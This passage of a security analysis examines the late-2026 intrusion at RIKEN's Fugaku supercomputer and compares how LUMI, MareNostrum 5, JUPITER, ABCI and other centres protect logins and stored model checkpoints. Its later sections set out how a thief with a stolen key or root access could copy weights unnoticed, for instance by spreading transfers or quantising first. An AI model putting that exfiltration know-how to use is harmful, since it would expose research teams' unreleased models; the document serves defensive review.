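Several details of this case make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The intruders are known to have searched home directories, where they found the private keys and where research files were also stored. They had altered some of the servers, which makes any logs on those servers less trustworthy. As in 2020, an intruder with administrator access could have read files and left little trace. The known losses grew during the investigation, from names and email addresses on 16 November to home addresses and a count of 430 keys on 20 November.

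There is weak evidence that the intruders did not copy research data or model weights. Collecting keys and trying them elsewhere is typical of intruders who want to spread to more machines, and who may have no interest in climate simulations or model weights. RIKEN's investigators also found traces of the key collection, so the logs evidently captured some activity in home directories. A bulk copy of many terabytes would probably have shown up too, though a selective copy of a few files might not have.

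### The corrected cause

On 16 November, RIKEN said it was still investigating exactly how the intruders had got in. But the first item on its list of measures to prevent a repeat was fixing "the exploited software vulnerability", which implied that it already suspected a software flaw. Press reports interpreted it that way.

On 3 December, RIKEN told the ministry's committee that the intruders had exploited a combination of several individual settings, not a software vulnerability. GameBusiness.jp notes that installing a security update would therefore not have kept them out.

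RIKEN has not published the settings, so this example of how such a combination can arise is hypothetical, and the real chain may have looked quite different. A status page's web server needs some connection to the systems that monitor the machine, because its figures come from them. A monitoring server might accept any request from the web server and also hold a login for other internal servers. An administrator can justify each arrangement separately, but together they would let someone who controls the public page reach the inside of the network, even if every program involved is fully up to date.

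Most routine checks are poor at finding this kind of fault. A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws, and the software had no flaw to find. Scans for unauthorised services would not have flagged the status page, because RIKEN had put it there on purpose. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, is more likely to find the fault because the testers can combine small weaknesses as an intruder would.

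RIKEN's *HPC用チェックリスト* (2023), a questionnaire about Fugaku for prospective users, states that RIKEN had the machine's operating systems and middleware tested once a year and after updates, but not its applications. RIKEN also had no web application firewall, a filter that screens requests to a website for signs of attack, and explained that Fugaku offered no content or system to which one would apply. Yet the same questionnaire gives the address of the public status page, which RIKEN seems not to have thought of as something an intruder might use. These answers were three years old at the time of the intrusion, and RIKEN may have changed its practice since. A firewall might also have let the intruders through if their requests looked normal.

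RIKEN's *Notice on the use of single tendering procedures* (2026), published on 30 April, announced an update of Fugaku's "security-related systems (such as operating systems)", with a contract expected in June. If RIKEN's corrected account is right, newer operating systems would not have closed this route unless someone had also reviewed the settings.

The government had given a more relevant warning on 5 November, five days before the intrusion began, when Japan's national cybersecurity office asked businesses to check which of their systems were visible from the internet and to expose as few as possible. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the notice, attackers appeared to be scanning public websites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI, and had got in through functions that nobody had meant to expose. The newspaper's headline added that they might be combining weaknesses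 that each posed little risk. RIKEN later described a similar method, but has not said whether the intruders used AI.

### Shared responsibility on paper

In July 2021, a few months after opening Fugaku for general use, RIKEN set out its security arrangements in a white paper, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー*. RIKEN adopted a shared responsibility model like those of commercial cloud companies. It was responsible for the computers, storage, system software, network and building, and users for their own data, accounts and credentials.

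The intrusion began on RIKEN's side of that line. The white paper lists three main networks: a zone for systems connected to the internet, Fugaku's own network, and the staff's office network. RIKEN stated that the office network was completely separate from Fugaku's and that the two could not communicate. It did not say the same of the internet-connected systems, and it did not mention a separate management network, which NIST recommends. RIKEN has now made separating public services from the management network a condition of restarting Fugaku, so the earlier separation was evidently inadequate.

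Katsunari Yoshioka, a security researcher at Yokohama National University, raised the same point soon after the first report. He said that because the intruders had reached several servers, investigators needed to check whether RIKEN had properly isolated critical internal systems from those open to the internet, and whether its access controls were adequate. Ifeng's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026) relays these remarks from the newspaper Nikkei Asia.

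RIKEN's firewall also allowed outgoing traffic almost without restriction, though it blocked incoming traffic by default and allowed only approved services. This helps researchers, who constantly download software and send results home, but an intruder already inside can use the same freedom to send files out. RIKEN has not explained how the keys left the machine or publicly established that they left by this route.

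Some users also neglected a duty that the white paper assigns to them by leaving private keys on Fugaku without passphrases. But the white paper mentions credential management only in general terms and sets no rule about passphrases.

RIKEN was also better placed than users to see the problem. Davenport's point that administrators never see a user's private key does not apply to keys stored on the centre's own disks, and administrators can usually tell from the file whether a key is encrypted. Within a week of discovering the intrusion, RIKEN had sorted the 430 keys into protected and unprotected. It could have done a similar count beforehand and written to the owners of unprotected keys, if its rules on the privacy of users' files allowed that.

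Dividing responsibility is a sensible way to assign duties, but an intruder who gets past one party's defences can exploit the other's mistakes. In this intrusion, a fault in RIKEN's network exposed carelessly stored keys, which in turn put at risk other institutions that had no part in the agreement.

### Kyoto and the other HPCI centres

On the day the news broke, Kyoto University's computing institute decided to require multi-factor authentication so that nobody could use private keys from Fugaku to enter the university's supercomputer, Ifeng reports. This is the right defence for a centre that cannot know which of its users' keys are stolen, and it works even if a key's owner has not read RIKEN's email.

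Multi-factor authentication for Fugaku logins would not have prevented the intrusion, because the intruders did not need to log in as users. In the 2023 questionnaire, RIKEN said that it did not offer multi-factor authentication and was considering one-time codes. Such codes would have helped if a thief had instead stolen keys to Fugaku from another centre.

HPCI had a smaller incident five years earlier. In autumn 2021, the University of Tokyo found that someone had gained administrator access to a temporary server it used to manage HPCI users. According to the university's *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), the intruder may have obtained about 400 user IDs with encrypted passwords, along with the logins of three administrators. The intruder had access from 15 September to 5 October, whereas Fugaku's operators noticed the suspicious traffic within about two days. Both intrusions began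 on a supporting server rather than on the supercomputer itself, and such servers are easy to overlook because they do no scientific work.

Seki said the ministry would consider how to quickly strengthen information security across HPCI and other national research infrastructure, including by applying the lessons from Fugaku. A senior official told Nikkei Asia that the ministry had already spent two or three years improving defences, but that threats had grown so fast in recent months that adding to existing measures was no longer enough.

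### Budget, contractor and restart

Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen (88 million dollars) to run in the 2026 financial year. About 13 billion yen of that goes on electricity, utilities and other operating expenses, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited by Ifeng. RIKEN said the running costs include cybersecurity, but acknowledged that the amount is comparatively small and did not give a figure.

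A small share is not surprising for a machine with such a large electricity bill, and it does not prove that RIKEN spent too little. More money might not have prevented this intrusion. Separating a web page from a management network takes little equipment, but it requires skilled people with enough time to examine how the settings interact, and research institutes with flat budgets find it hard to pay for them. RIKEN had also been making Fugaku easier for outside researchers to use, for instance by supporting data exchange over the network, and each new connection gives those people more to examine.

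RIKEN's use of a contractor may have slowed the response to the intrusion, though it has not emerged as a cause. About a day passed between the contractor's detection of the traffic and confirmation. RIKEN plans to change how roles in operation and maintenance are divided so that it can act faster in an emergency. Outsiders cannot judge how well the old division worked, because RIKEN does not publish the contract or its specifications.

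RIKEN will decide on a restart date only after it has separated public services from the management network, rebuilt the affected servers, revised the network's layout and introduced AI-based security measures. It is also setting up an investigation committee with outside experts and drawing up a reform plan for the whole institute. By 5 December, Fugaku had been closed for three weeks, longer than the thirteen days CSCS needed in 2020. Rebuilding servers is slower than changing everyone's keys, but new keys do not remove any hidden ways back in that an intruder may have left on servers they controlled.

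### A checkpoint on Fugaku

A team with an unreleased model on Fugaku in mid-November should assume that someone may have copied it. Fugaku gave each job its own compute nodes but shared its login nodes, network and storage among users. RIKEN did not encrypt stored data, so only file permissions separated one project's data from another's. Companies could pay extra to have nodes to themselves and keep their results unpublished, but the 2023 questionnaire mentions no separate storage for them.

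RIKEN's statements about files mostly concern home directories, but teams usually keep large checkpoints in the separate data areas that a centre assigns to projects. An administrator key for Fugaku's servers would presumably give access to those areas as well. The intruders had up to four days, and Fugaku's main link to Japan's academic network carries 100 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to copy weights the size of Apertus's in that time.

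It is harder to tell whether users' files were altered, because RIKEN's public statements about those files concern leakage. RIKEN has confirmed that the intruders placed or changed scripts on some servers, but press accounts of its three reports mention no check of users' files for changes. A team that had recorded hashes of its checkpoints and kept them elsewhere can check whether the checkpoints changed once it regains access. A team without hashes could compare the files with a copy held outside Fugaku. If it has neither, the safest course is to return to an earlier version that it can verify, or to train again.

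Many teams may have no copy of their data outside Fugaku. RIKEN does not back up users' data and tells users to make their own backups. While Fugaku is closed, a team that relied on its storage cannot continue training or even inspect its files.

Teams that did make backups still face a risk, because copying checkpoints automatically to another supercomputer or a cloud service requires a credential, which is convenient to keep in the home directory on Fugaku. RIKEN's first report listed both SSH keys and cloud access keys among the files that intruders may have taken, although the later count of 430 covers only private keys. A stolen credential of either kind could let its holder read, change or delete the backup too. Teams can limit this risk by giving the backup job a credential that can add new files but cannot read or overwrite old ones, or by having the outside machine fetch the checkpoints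 so that no credential for the backup is stored on Fugaku.

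## Logging in to LUMI, MareNostrum 5, JUPITER and ABCI

The intruders at Fugaku collected 430 private keys to other institutions' machines. How useful a stolen key is depends on the centre that accepts it. Some centres accept a registered key from anywhere until its owner removes it. Others check the login's network address, or require the owner to renew the key every day with a password and a code.

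These designs can be compared using one scenario, in which a thief copies a private key from a researcher's laptop, along with the config file that lists the user name and the supercomputer's address. The key has no passphrase, or the thief guesses it. The researcher, who belongs to a team that is training a model, notices nothing.

If the login succeeds, the thief can do whatever the researcher can do. On a shared supercomputer, this normally includes reading the project's checkpoints, often changing or deleting them, and using the project's computing time, all without root access.

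### LUMI

CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, leaves much of the identity checking to universities. Once a funder has granted computing time to a project, Puhuri, a Nordic allocation system, passes the project and its member list to LUMI. Each member then registers with MyAccessID, an identity service run by GÉANT, the association of Europe's research networks. The member picks their university from a list and logs in on its page, and the university confirms their identity to MyAccessID. With this arrangement, called federated login, CSC never handles the university password. LUMI offers other ways to register in some countries and requires an institutional email address.

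The member then pastes a public key into the MyAccessID profile. Puhuri's *Adding SSH key to MyAccessID profile* says the key takes one or two hours to reach the machine. LUMI emails the user name to the member. CSC's own customers register their keys in a separate portal, MyCSC. LUMI's *SSH authentication* says command-line users cannot log in with a password.

LUMI also ignores any key that users place in their .ssh folder on the machine, according to the course notes *Exercises 1* (2026). On an ordinary Linux server, users can authorise new keys by adding them to a file in that folder. A thief who logs in once with a stolen key can therefore add another and still have access after the owner cancels the stolen one. To add a key on LUMI, the thief would also have to get into the owner's MyAccessID or MyCSC account.

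This protection works only if the login nodes are configured correctly. NEMO, a cluster at the University of Freiburg, has the same rule, but its login nodes mistakenly accepted locally stored keys. The operators corrected the error in January 2026, according to NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026).

In the laptop scenario, the stolen key works on LUMI from any address, as far as the documentation shows. It has no expiry date, so the thief keeps access until the owner deletes the key or the account closes. If deleting a key takes as long to take effect as adding one, the thief has another hour or two after the deletion, which is enough time to copy weights the size of Apertus's several times on an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

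### JUPITER

At Jülich, users must belong to an active project and apply for an account through the JuDoor portal, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Getting access to systems*, last updated in 2022. *Accessing the machines, intro* (Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, 2025) explains the next steps for new users. The course uses JURECA, an older machine at the same centre, so JUPITER's procedure may differ.

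Jülich restricts where users can log in from. When users register a public key in JuDoor, they put a condition in front of it, such as from="93.199.0.0/16". The server then rejects the key if the connection comes from an address outside that range. The "/16" fixes the first two of the address's four numbers, so the range covers 65,536 addresses. Allowing only a single address would be safer, but home connections often change theirs, which would lock the user out.

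A thief in another country who tries the copied key will fail. The thief would need a computer inside the allowed address range, which might cover a whole university or many thousands of an internet provider's customers. Someone who still controls the researcher's laptop can connect through it. The restriction therefore works best against thieves who collect hundreds of keys and try them from one place, and less well against someone who wants a particular team's model.

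The course also has users add a second range, 10.0.0.0/8, so that they can connect from the login node to the compute nodes running their jobs. Organisations use these addresses inside their own networks, so an intruder who already had another account at Jülich could presumably use the stolen key from there, whatever the owner's home IP address.

Jülich also offers one-time codes. A phone app and the server share a secret, which each combines with the current time to compute a short code that changes every 30 seconds. A thief who has copied only the SSH key cannot compute the code. NFDI Jupyter, a German research-data service, explains how to set up the codes in JuDoor, and Jupyter-JSC's *2 Factor Authentication* describes their use in Jülich's web-based programming service. Neither guide shows that SSH logins need a code, and the 2025 course does not require one. If JUPITER works the same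 way, the codes protect web logins, but a thief with a stolen key can still log in over SSH.

### MareNostrum 5

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *MareNostrum 5* describes accounts as personal and non-transferable. The project manager has to request access for each additional person. The centre then issues the login details. Participants in a training school run by SIESTA (2024), for example, received theirs at their institutional email addresses. Users connect by SSH to a public login node or a data-transfer node. They manage their passwords on one of the transfer nodes, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Using MareNostrum*.

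Barcelona Supercomputing Center's most unusual rule is its ban on outgoing connections. The centre explains in its answers to users' questions that its clusters accept incoming connections but cannot open outgoing ones, even to other machines in the same institution. A firewall can enforce this because it can detect which side starts each connection. Users have to start every transfer from outside, whether they are uploading what they need or downloading their results.

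The rule would have hindered the intruders of May 2020, who moved from one centre to another. An intruder who finds someone's LUMI key on MareNostrum 5 cannot use it from there and has to copy it to another machine first. A cryptocurrency mining program cannot contact its server, and a malicious software package in a training job cannot send the model's weights to the package's author.

However, the rule does very little to stop the laptop thief, because the firewall allows connections from outside. The thief can download the checkpoints as any team member would. The centre's guides mention no second factor, expiry date or address restriction. They also indicate that users can authorise keys in their own accounts, so the thief could add another one. Someone would then have to check every authorised key in the account, not just remove the stolen one.

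The rule also inconveniences people who train models. In *BOOM*, Ciccone describes training a model with 14 billion parameters on 400 of the machine's GPUs, with no internet access and only three months to use the grant. The usual tools for installing software and fetching data need the internet, so files have to be copied in with a program called rsync. Ciccone's larger aim is to train one model across several European supercomputers that regularly exchange updates over the internet, which is difficult if the machines cannot open connections. The only remedy Ciccone suggests is to negotiate with administrators and management.

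At Jülich, the login nodes can reach the internet but the compute nodes cannot. Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani demonstrate this with a small program that learns to recognise cats. It fails on a compute node because it cannot download its pictures there, so students download them on the login node and resubmit the job. This is easier for researchers than Barcelona's rule, but it allows outgoing connections from the machines that an attacker with a stolen key would log in to.

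### ABCI

Applicants for ABCI submit a research theme, which the operators review against the terms of use. The operators then create a group for the project, and the applicant's "Responsible Person" can add more users. Each user needs a separate account, so the employees of a company may not share one. Users register their public keys in ABCI's portal.

To log in to ABCI, a user first connects to an access server, which is reachable from the internet but offers no command line. It only relays a second SSH connection to the interactive node, ABCI's name for a login node, and it ends the session if the user presses any key. The interactive nodes, where users run their own programs, are not directly exposed to the internet. Someone scanning from outside therefore cannot attack a flaw in their SSH software, and the operators have one entry point to monitor or shut off.

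Although ABCI calls this two-step authentication, its sample configuration uses the same key file for both steps, so a thief who copies that file can pass both. After the 2020 attack, ARCHER was stricter, requiring a password as well as a key. ABCI's guide mentions neither a second factor nor an expiry date, so a stolen key presumably works until someone removes it from the portal.

ABCI accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys, while LUMI requires 4,096 bits. Longer keys are harder to break by calculation, but they give no extra protection if someone steals the private key file.

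| | LUMI (most projects) | MareNostrum 5 | Jülich (JURECA course) | ABCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves or identifies users | Home university, through MyAccessID | Project manager requests, centre issues account | Jülich, for members of an active project | Operators review the group, its Responsible Person adds users |
| Federated login | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned for SSH accounts | None mentioned |
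| Accepted for SSH | RSA (4,096 bits) or ed25519 keys | Passwords and keys | Keys (course uses ed25519) | RSA (2,048 bits or more), ECDSA or Ed25519 keys |
| Expiry of keys | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Second factor for SSH | None mentioned | None mentioned | None in the course | None mentioned |
| Restricted source address | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes | None mentioned |
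| Outgoing internet access | Not stated | No | Login nodes only | Not stated |
| Date of page | Undated | Undated | March 2025 | Undated |
| Source | LUMI | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani | ABCI |

If a login guide does not mention a second factor, the centre probably did not require one when it wrote the guide, because users would need to know about it to log in. This reasoning does not apply to monitoring, because a centre may watch for logins from unusual places without telling anyone.

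### Keys that expire within a day

CSCS has dealt with stolen keys more thoroughly at Alps. According to CSCS's *Using SSH*, every user must have multi-factor authentication and get their SSH key signed before using it. The user logs in to CSCS and submits the public key, and CSCS returns a certificate, a small file that ties the key to the user's account until an expiry time. The login nodes check CSCS's signature and the expiry time, so they do not need a permanent list of each user's keys. A certificate lasts one day by default, and users can request one that lasts only a minute.

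A private key copied from a laptop is useless on Alps without a valid certificate. But the certificate is usually in the same folder, so a careful thief would take both and could use them for up to a day. The owner can cut off this access sooner by revoking the certificate, which takes effect at once on all CSCS systems. The thief would then need the owner's CSCS login to get a new certificate.

Short-lived certificates mainly prevent lasting access, since a day is still enough time to copy the weights of a finished model. A thief who steals an early checkpoint in April cannot use the same login files to steal a better one in July. Keys that researchers leave on other supercomputers also soon become useless. RIKEN emailed its users almost 48 hours after confirming the Fugaku intrusion, and by then any one-day certificates the intruders had taken would have expired.

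A thief who keeps control of the laptop is harder to stop, because they can take each new certificate as it arrives or use a session that the owner has opened. The code app must therefore be on a different device. KIT warns its users that an attacker could otherwise steal both the password and the code. KIT also accepts hardware security keys, which store the secret part of the key internally, so a thief can't get it by copying files from the laptop.

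Several other centres have adopted certificates:

- CINECA, which runs Leonardo in Italy, issues a certificate for 12 hours after the user enters a one-time code, according to CINECA's *Access to the Systems*.
- The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing built its own certificate system for Isambard-AI, a British machine. StackHPC, a company that builds research computing systems, has extended the Bristol software for projects that span several institutions.
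- CSC requires 24-hour certificates on Roihu, its new Finnish national machine.

CSC thus applies a stricter rule on Roihu than to most projects on LUMI, probably because LUMI opened years earlier and serves users from many countries whose projects and habits already depend on ordinary keys. CSCS finished the change on Alps when it retired its older key service in the second quarter of 2026.

### One identity for several machines

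LUMI is moving to certificates through the EuroHPC Federation Platform, which a consortium led by CSC developed as a common point of access to Europe's public supercomputers. According to a presentation by Oster, users prove who they are with a biometric passport or a national electronic identity. This is stronger proof of identity than an institutional email address, but it does not by itself determine which nationalities may use a machine. Lanzanova (2026) says the platform also supports people without a university login, such as company staff.

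The platform requires a second factor for every interaction, including requests for SSH certificates, and provides one if the user's home institution does not. It issues the certificates with Danish software that WAYF, Denmark's login federation, describes as a replacement for static keys. GÉANT explains that each participating machine has to trust the issuer and match the user's MyAccessID identifier to a local account.

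EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026) announced the opening on 15 April, at first only for new projects and allocations. LUMI now has separate login instructions for projects managed through the platform and for all others, which use ordinary keys. Users at the Czech centre IT4Innovations verify their identity with a passport and can then link it to an existing account, according to the centre's *EFP Account*. OpenEuroLLM announced its large grant four months before the platform opened, so its members presumably still use the older logins on most of its four machines.

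The platform reduces the harm from losing an SSH key but increases the harm from losing control of an identity. GÉANT promotes the convenience of using a single identity to log in to the platform and, by SSH, to the machines connected to it. A thief who takes over that identity, including its second factor, could request certificates for every connected machine where the researcher has a project. For someone working on OpenEuroLLM, that might eventually mean all four. The certificate issuer is an even more valuable target, because anyone who obtained its signing key could pose as any user on the machines that trust it.

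Login security also depends heavily on users' home universities. If a university gives each person one password for nearly everything, as Bath did in 2020, a thief who learns that password needs only the second factor to log in. If the university also supplies the second factor, the supercomputing centre has to rely on the university to issue and replace it carefully.

Researchers often use the same key on several machines or leave one machine's key on another, so separate logins are not much safer in practice than a shared identity. A shared identity can be blocked in one place, whereas in May 2020 each centre had to cancel keys itself. The federated design seems better than long-lived keys, provided that each centre can also block a user or the issuer on its own.

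### Programs that log in by themselves

Second factors and daily certificates make it harder for programs to log in automatically, the problem British staff had raised in 2020. A team training a model may, for example, use a program that copies checkpoints to its university every night. When the University of Manitoba made multi-factor authentication compulsory on its Grex cluster in January 2024, it asked people with automated connections to contact support staff before enrolling, according to the university's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) on Grex*.

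People who log in many times a day object to entering a code each time. Under RWTH Aachen's *MFA* rules, users who register an SSH key need a second factor only once every ten hours. If Aachen does not limit this exemption to the user's own computer, a thief with a copy of the key could log in without a code during those ten hours.

For automated work, CSCS provides service accounts with API keys, which a program presents in place of a password and code. The nightly copying job can use a key to obtain its own certificates. But the key has to be stored where the program can read it, and someone who copies it may be able to request new certificates until CSCS or the team cancels it. A team can reduce the damage by giving the service account read-only access to the files it has to copy, although a thief can still take the model if those files are the checkpoints.

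## Checkpoints on LUMI's shared file system

Once someone has logged in to LUMI, file permissions are the main barrier between them and other projects' checkpoints. They work well against ordinary users but not against an intruder with root access.

LUMI keeps users' files mainly on Lustre, an open-source parallel file system. The training text *Using Lustre* (2025) describes four Lustre systems built from hard disks, with about 18 petabytes each, and a smaller, faster one built from flash memory. Metadata servers hold the names, permissions and locations of files, and other servers hold the contents. To open a file, a node gets the locations of its pieces from a metadata server, then fetches the pieces directly from the servers that hold them. All of LUMI's nodes share this storage, according to *LUMI supercomputer*, a manual from the research group VachaLab.

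Each project has a scratch directory, which LUMI recommends for checkpoints. It holds 50 terabytes by default and up to 500 on request.

### Owner, group and everyone else

Linux gives every file an owner, a group and nine permission flags. *Unix File Permissions*, from the American supercomputing centre NERSC, explains that three flags set whether the owner can read, write or execute the file, three do the same for the group, and three for everyone else. If a checkpoint's flags are rw-rw----, its owner and group members can read and change it, but other ordinary users cannot open it.

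On CSC's machines, each project has its own group. According to CSC's *How do the project and scratch file permissions work?*, an administrator account owns the project's directories, the group can read and write in them, and new files inherit the group. Every member can therefore read and change every checkpoint there unless someone tightens the permissions. Each home directory is accessible only to its user.

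A common accident on shared computers is that a researcher who has trouble sharing a file opens it to everyone. On LUMI, this should not expose a checkpoint to other projects. LUMI (2026) states in its list of security measures that users can restrict access within their project but cannot extend it beyond the project. LUMI probably enforces this with a parent directory that is closed to outsiders and that users cannot reopen. Closing a parent directory protects all the files inside it (UCR HPCC, *File Permission Advice*).

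Other centres rely more on users to protect their files. According to Cenaero's *Umask*, new files on the Belgian supercomputer Lucia are readable by everyone by default, although home directories are closed to other users. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) describes a stricter approach, in which changes to the Linux kernel stop ordinary users from making any file accessible to everyone or sharing it with a group they do not belong to.

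Those changes also cover temporary directories such as /tmp, where all users can write. LUMI's login nodes have one, and LUMI's operators suggest using it to unpack archives. A checkpoint unpacked there is outside the project's closed directory, so only its own file permissions protect it. If the user has loosened them, anyone logged in to that node may be able to copy the checkpoint.

### Who belongs to the group

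A project's leader can add any registered LUMI user to it. The terms of use of LUMI (2026) require the leader to make sure that someone has checked each member's identity and to keep the member list up to date. A user whom the leader adds carelessly gets access to every checkpoint that the team has left at the default settings.

*It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 researchers and 10 administrators at 12 institutions about how they manage access to shared research computers. Twelve of the researchers said their teams relied more on trust than on formal rules. Five described broad default permissions that exposed project data. One team copied datasets into a directory for a temporary collaborator, as the administrators had asked, then discovered he could open all the other directories in the team's folder. Former members sometimes kept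 their access because nobody remembered to revoke it.

These interviews show how files become exposed but not how often. Published counts are scarce, and the closest one dates from 2010. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at a Texas supercomputing centre that closed them by default. Only one user had given their group read and write access. The count did not cover other kinds of exposure, but it suggests that most people keep the default, so a centre's choice of default matters a great deal.

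The Swedish National Audit Office's *Shortcomings in higher education institutions’ management of research data requiring protection* (2023) found that the 24 universities and colleges it covered lacked effective security for research data that needed protection, and often did not know which data that was. The audit assessed the institutions' practices, so it is only indirect evidence about files on supercomputers.

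On LUMI, checkpoints seem more likely to be exposed because a group has too many members than because someone set the wrong permission flag. A team can reduce the risk by closing the checkpoint directory to most members or, if it can get a second project, by keeping finished checkpoints there and limiting that project to a few members.

### Root access on one node

An intruder who gains root access on one login node, for instance through a kernel flaw, may be able to read every project's checkpoints, because all nodes share the same file system.

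Kielipankki's *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services* (2026) confirms this for CSC's supercomputers. Kielipankki is the Language Bank of Finland, and CSC runs its technical side. The document warns that a malicious user who gained administrator privileges could read all other users' data on the shared file systems. LUMI had "no additional security features" beyond those common to CSC's supercomputers. To reduce the risk, CSC's administrators monitor the machines and the security announcements for their operating system.

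Lustre has several features that can limit root's access, the simplest of which is root squash. As AWS's *Lustre root squash* explains, it makes the file system treat a node's root user as an ordinary user. This prevents some accidents but does little against a capable intruder. In a standard setup, the servers accept the identity the node reports, so an intruder with root can switch to the checkpoint owner's identity and read the file.

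A nodemap offers more protection. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes it as a set of rules that the servers apply to a range of network addresses. It can translate user identities and restrict a group of nodes to one subdirectory. If a node is restricted to project A's directory, a root user on that node cannot read project B's checkpoints.

Nodemaps work best when each customer has their own nodes, but projects on a shared supercomputer do not have their own. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) lists the limit of one tenant per node as one of the remaining problems. Lustre 2.17 introduced temporary nodemaps that a centre could create for each job, but these would not separate users on a shared login node. An intruder with root access might also fake another node's network address, unless the centre uses Lustre's optional cryptographic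 authentication.

According to Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024), Lustre can encrypt files on the node before sending them to storage. The node that uses a file still holds its contents unencrypted in memory, where an intruder with root access can read them. On a node without the key, even an intruder with root access would get only unreadable data.

| Lustre protection | Effect on an intruder with root access on one node | Used on LUMI? | Source |
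|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | None | Yes | LUMI |
| Root squash | Small | Not public | – |
| Nodemaps with subdirectory mounts | Confine the intruder to the directories that node may see | Not public | – |
| Encryption of project files | Protects files whose key is not on that node | No, as of June 2026 | Kielipankki |

Centres may keep their nodemap settings secret to avoid helping attackers, although *NCSA Lustre Site Update* (Maloney, 2025) openly discusses the use of nodemaps at NCSA, an American centre. Kielipankki's warning suggests that any nodemaps on LUMI do not separate projects from each other. If they did, an intruder with root access could not read everyone's data.

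Kaila wrote in *Cyber Security Statement for LUMI* (2021) that LUMI "strives to provide capabilities to process and store sensitive data", but five years later Kielipankki still judged CSC's supercomputers unsuitable for very sensitive data such as state secrets. LUMI's terms make users responsible for checking whether the service is secure enough for confidential material.

A team can encrypt its older checkpoints and keep the key off LUMI. Kielipankki suggests a similar method for sensitive data but warns that users have to manage the keys and may lose the data if they lose a key. This method is less practical for the newest checkpoint, which the training job needs in order to restart.

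### Copying 70 billion parameters

Poro 2 70B, a Finnish and English model trained on LUMI, is the kind of model a thief might want to copy, although its developers have released it. AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card* lists a Finnish university group and a European research project as partners.

Training software usually stores each parameter in 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A full checkpoint typically also contains a more precise master copy of the weights, at 4 bytes per parameter, so that rounding does not erase small updates. It also includes the two running averages that Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps for each parameter, at 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes.

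| | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 140 GB | 19 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 2 hours 11 minutes | 13 minutes |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed, which a single SSH transfer may not reach. At 0.1 gigabits per second, copying the weights would still take only about three hours. A thief would need the rest of the checkpoint only to resume the training run exactly where it stopped. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could also round each weight to 4 bits before copying, which would reduce the weights from 140 gigabytes to 35.

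LUMI's documentation gives no figure for normal outgoing traffic, but it gives some indication of how much data users move. Users have to copy out any results they want to keep. The weights would fill only 0.3% of a standard scratch allowance. LUMI offers staff help with transfers of 50 terabytes or more between two projects' object storage. Hunter and Lessig describe a project on six European supercomputers in *Running EU-wide Deep Learning projects for Weather*. Its training data exceeds a petabyte, about 7,000 times the size of the weights.

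The copy would therefore probably not be large enough to stand out. A thief could also spread it over a month, at less than half a megabit per second. Reading the files inside LUMI would look ordinary too, because researchers load the same weights whenever they test the model.

An unfamiliar destination is a better warning sign, as is an account that suddenly reads a whole checkpoint on a login node after months of only submitting jobs. LUMI's terms allow automated monitoring for intrusions, but whether this would catch such behaviour is not public. Its security measures mention blocking outgoing connections by default, but only for the servers behind its web interface. Blocking them on login nodes too, as MareNostrum 5 does, would not stop a thief with a working SSH key from copying a checkpoint.

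### Copies outside the file system

LUMI does not back up home, project or scratch directories. This leaves fewer hidden copies for an intruder to find, but teams have to make their own backups. In a question session recorded in *Getting Access to LUMI* (Lust, 2025), support staff recommended copying data regularly to a local cluster or to LUMI-O, LUMI's object storage. A copy on LUMI-O protects against a failure of Lustre but not against a fire, because LUMI-O is in the same data centre.

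Files on LUMI-O are also easier to expose by mistake. On Lustre, users cannot open a file to people outside the project, but on LUMI-O they can give access to other projects or to the whole internet. The standard setup gives each project a private and a public destination for uploads, according to LUMI's *Managing data*. Their names differ only in the last word, so a typing mistake in a copy command could publish an unreleased model. Users can also create a temporary link that gives anyone who has it access to a private file, according to LUMI's *Sharing access to data*.

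Programs use access keys to connect to LUMI-O. LUMI's instructions for connecting from a laptop have users save the key in a configuration file on the laptop. The key works without a login to LUMI itself, and users can extend its validity. All members of a project have the same rights to its data on LUMI-O, so someone who copies one member's key can reach the whole project's checkpoints, even if that member's SSH key is cancelled.

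Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of training runs, can create more copies of checkpoints. In Hunter and Lessig's project, one command sends a run's weights, measurements and logs to central storage and to MLflow, a widely used tracker. The supercomputers had no common system for storing passwords and access keys, so the team kept them in configuration files and audited those files carefully.

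Teams also upload checkpoints to private repositories on Hugging Face, a commercial platform for sharing models, often to prepare for a release. The platform's software normally saves the access token for these uploads in the user's home directory. Other LUMI users cannot read that directory, but an intruder with root access could take the token and use it to download the model from Hugging Face without sending any of it through the centre's network.

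LUMI does not automatically clear the scratch directory during a project. TildeOpen took just over a year to train, so its earliest checkpoints could have stayed there that long unless the team deleted them. When a project ends, its members can no longer run jobs but can still reach their files for 90 days, after which LUMI deletes them. This period is risky because the team may have stopped paying attention while its accounts still work. LUMI cannot delete copies on laptops, university clusters or commercial platforms, so the team needs its own record of where they are.

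### Altering a checkpoint

The default permissions let every project member read and change checkpoints. One researcher told Nath and colleagues that it was "very likely that one can delete the data of others" in shared folders. Another team kept a backup on Amazon's cloud for this reason.

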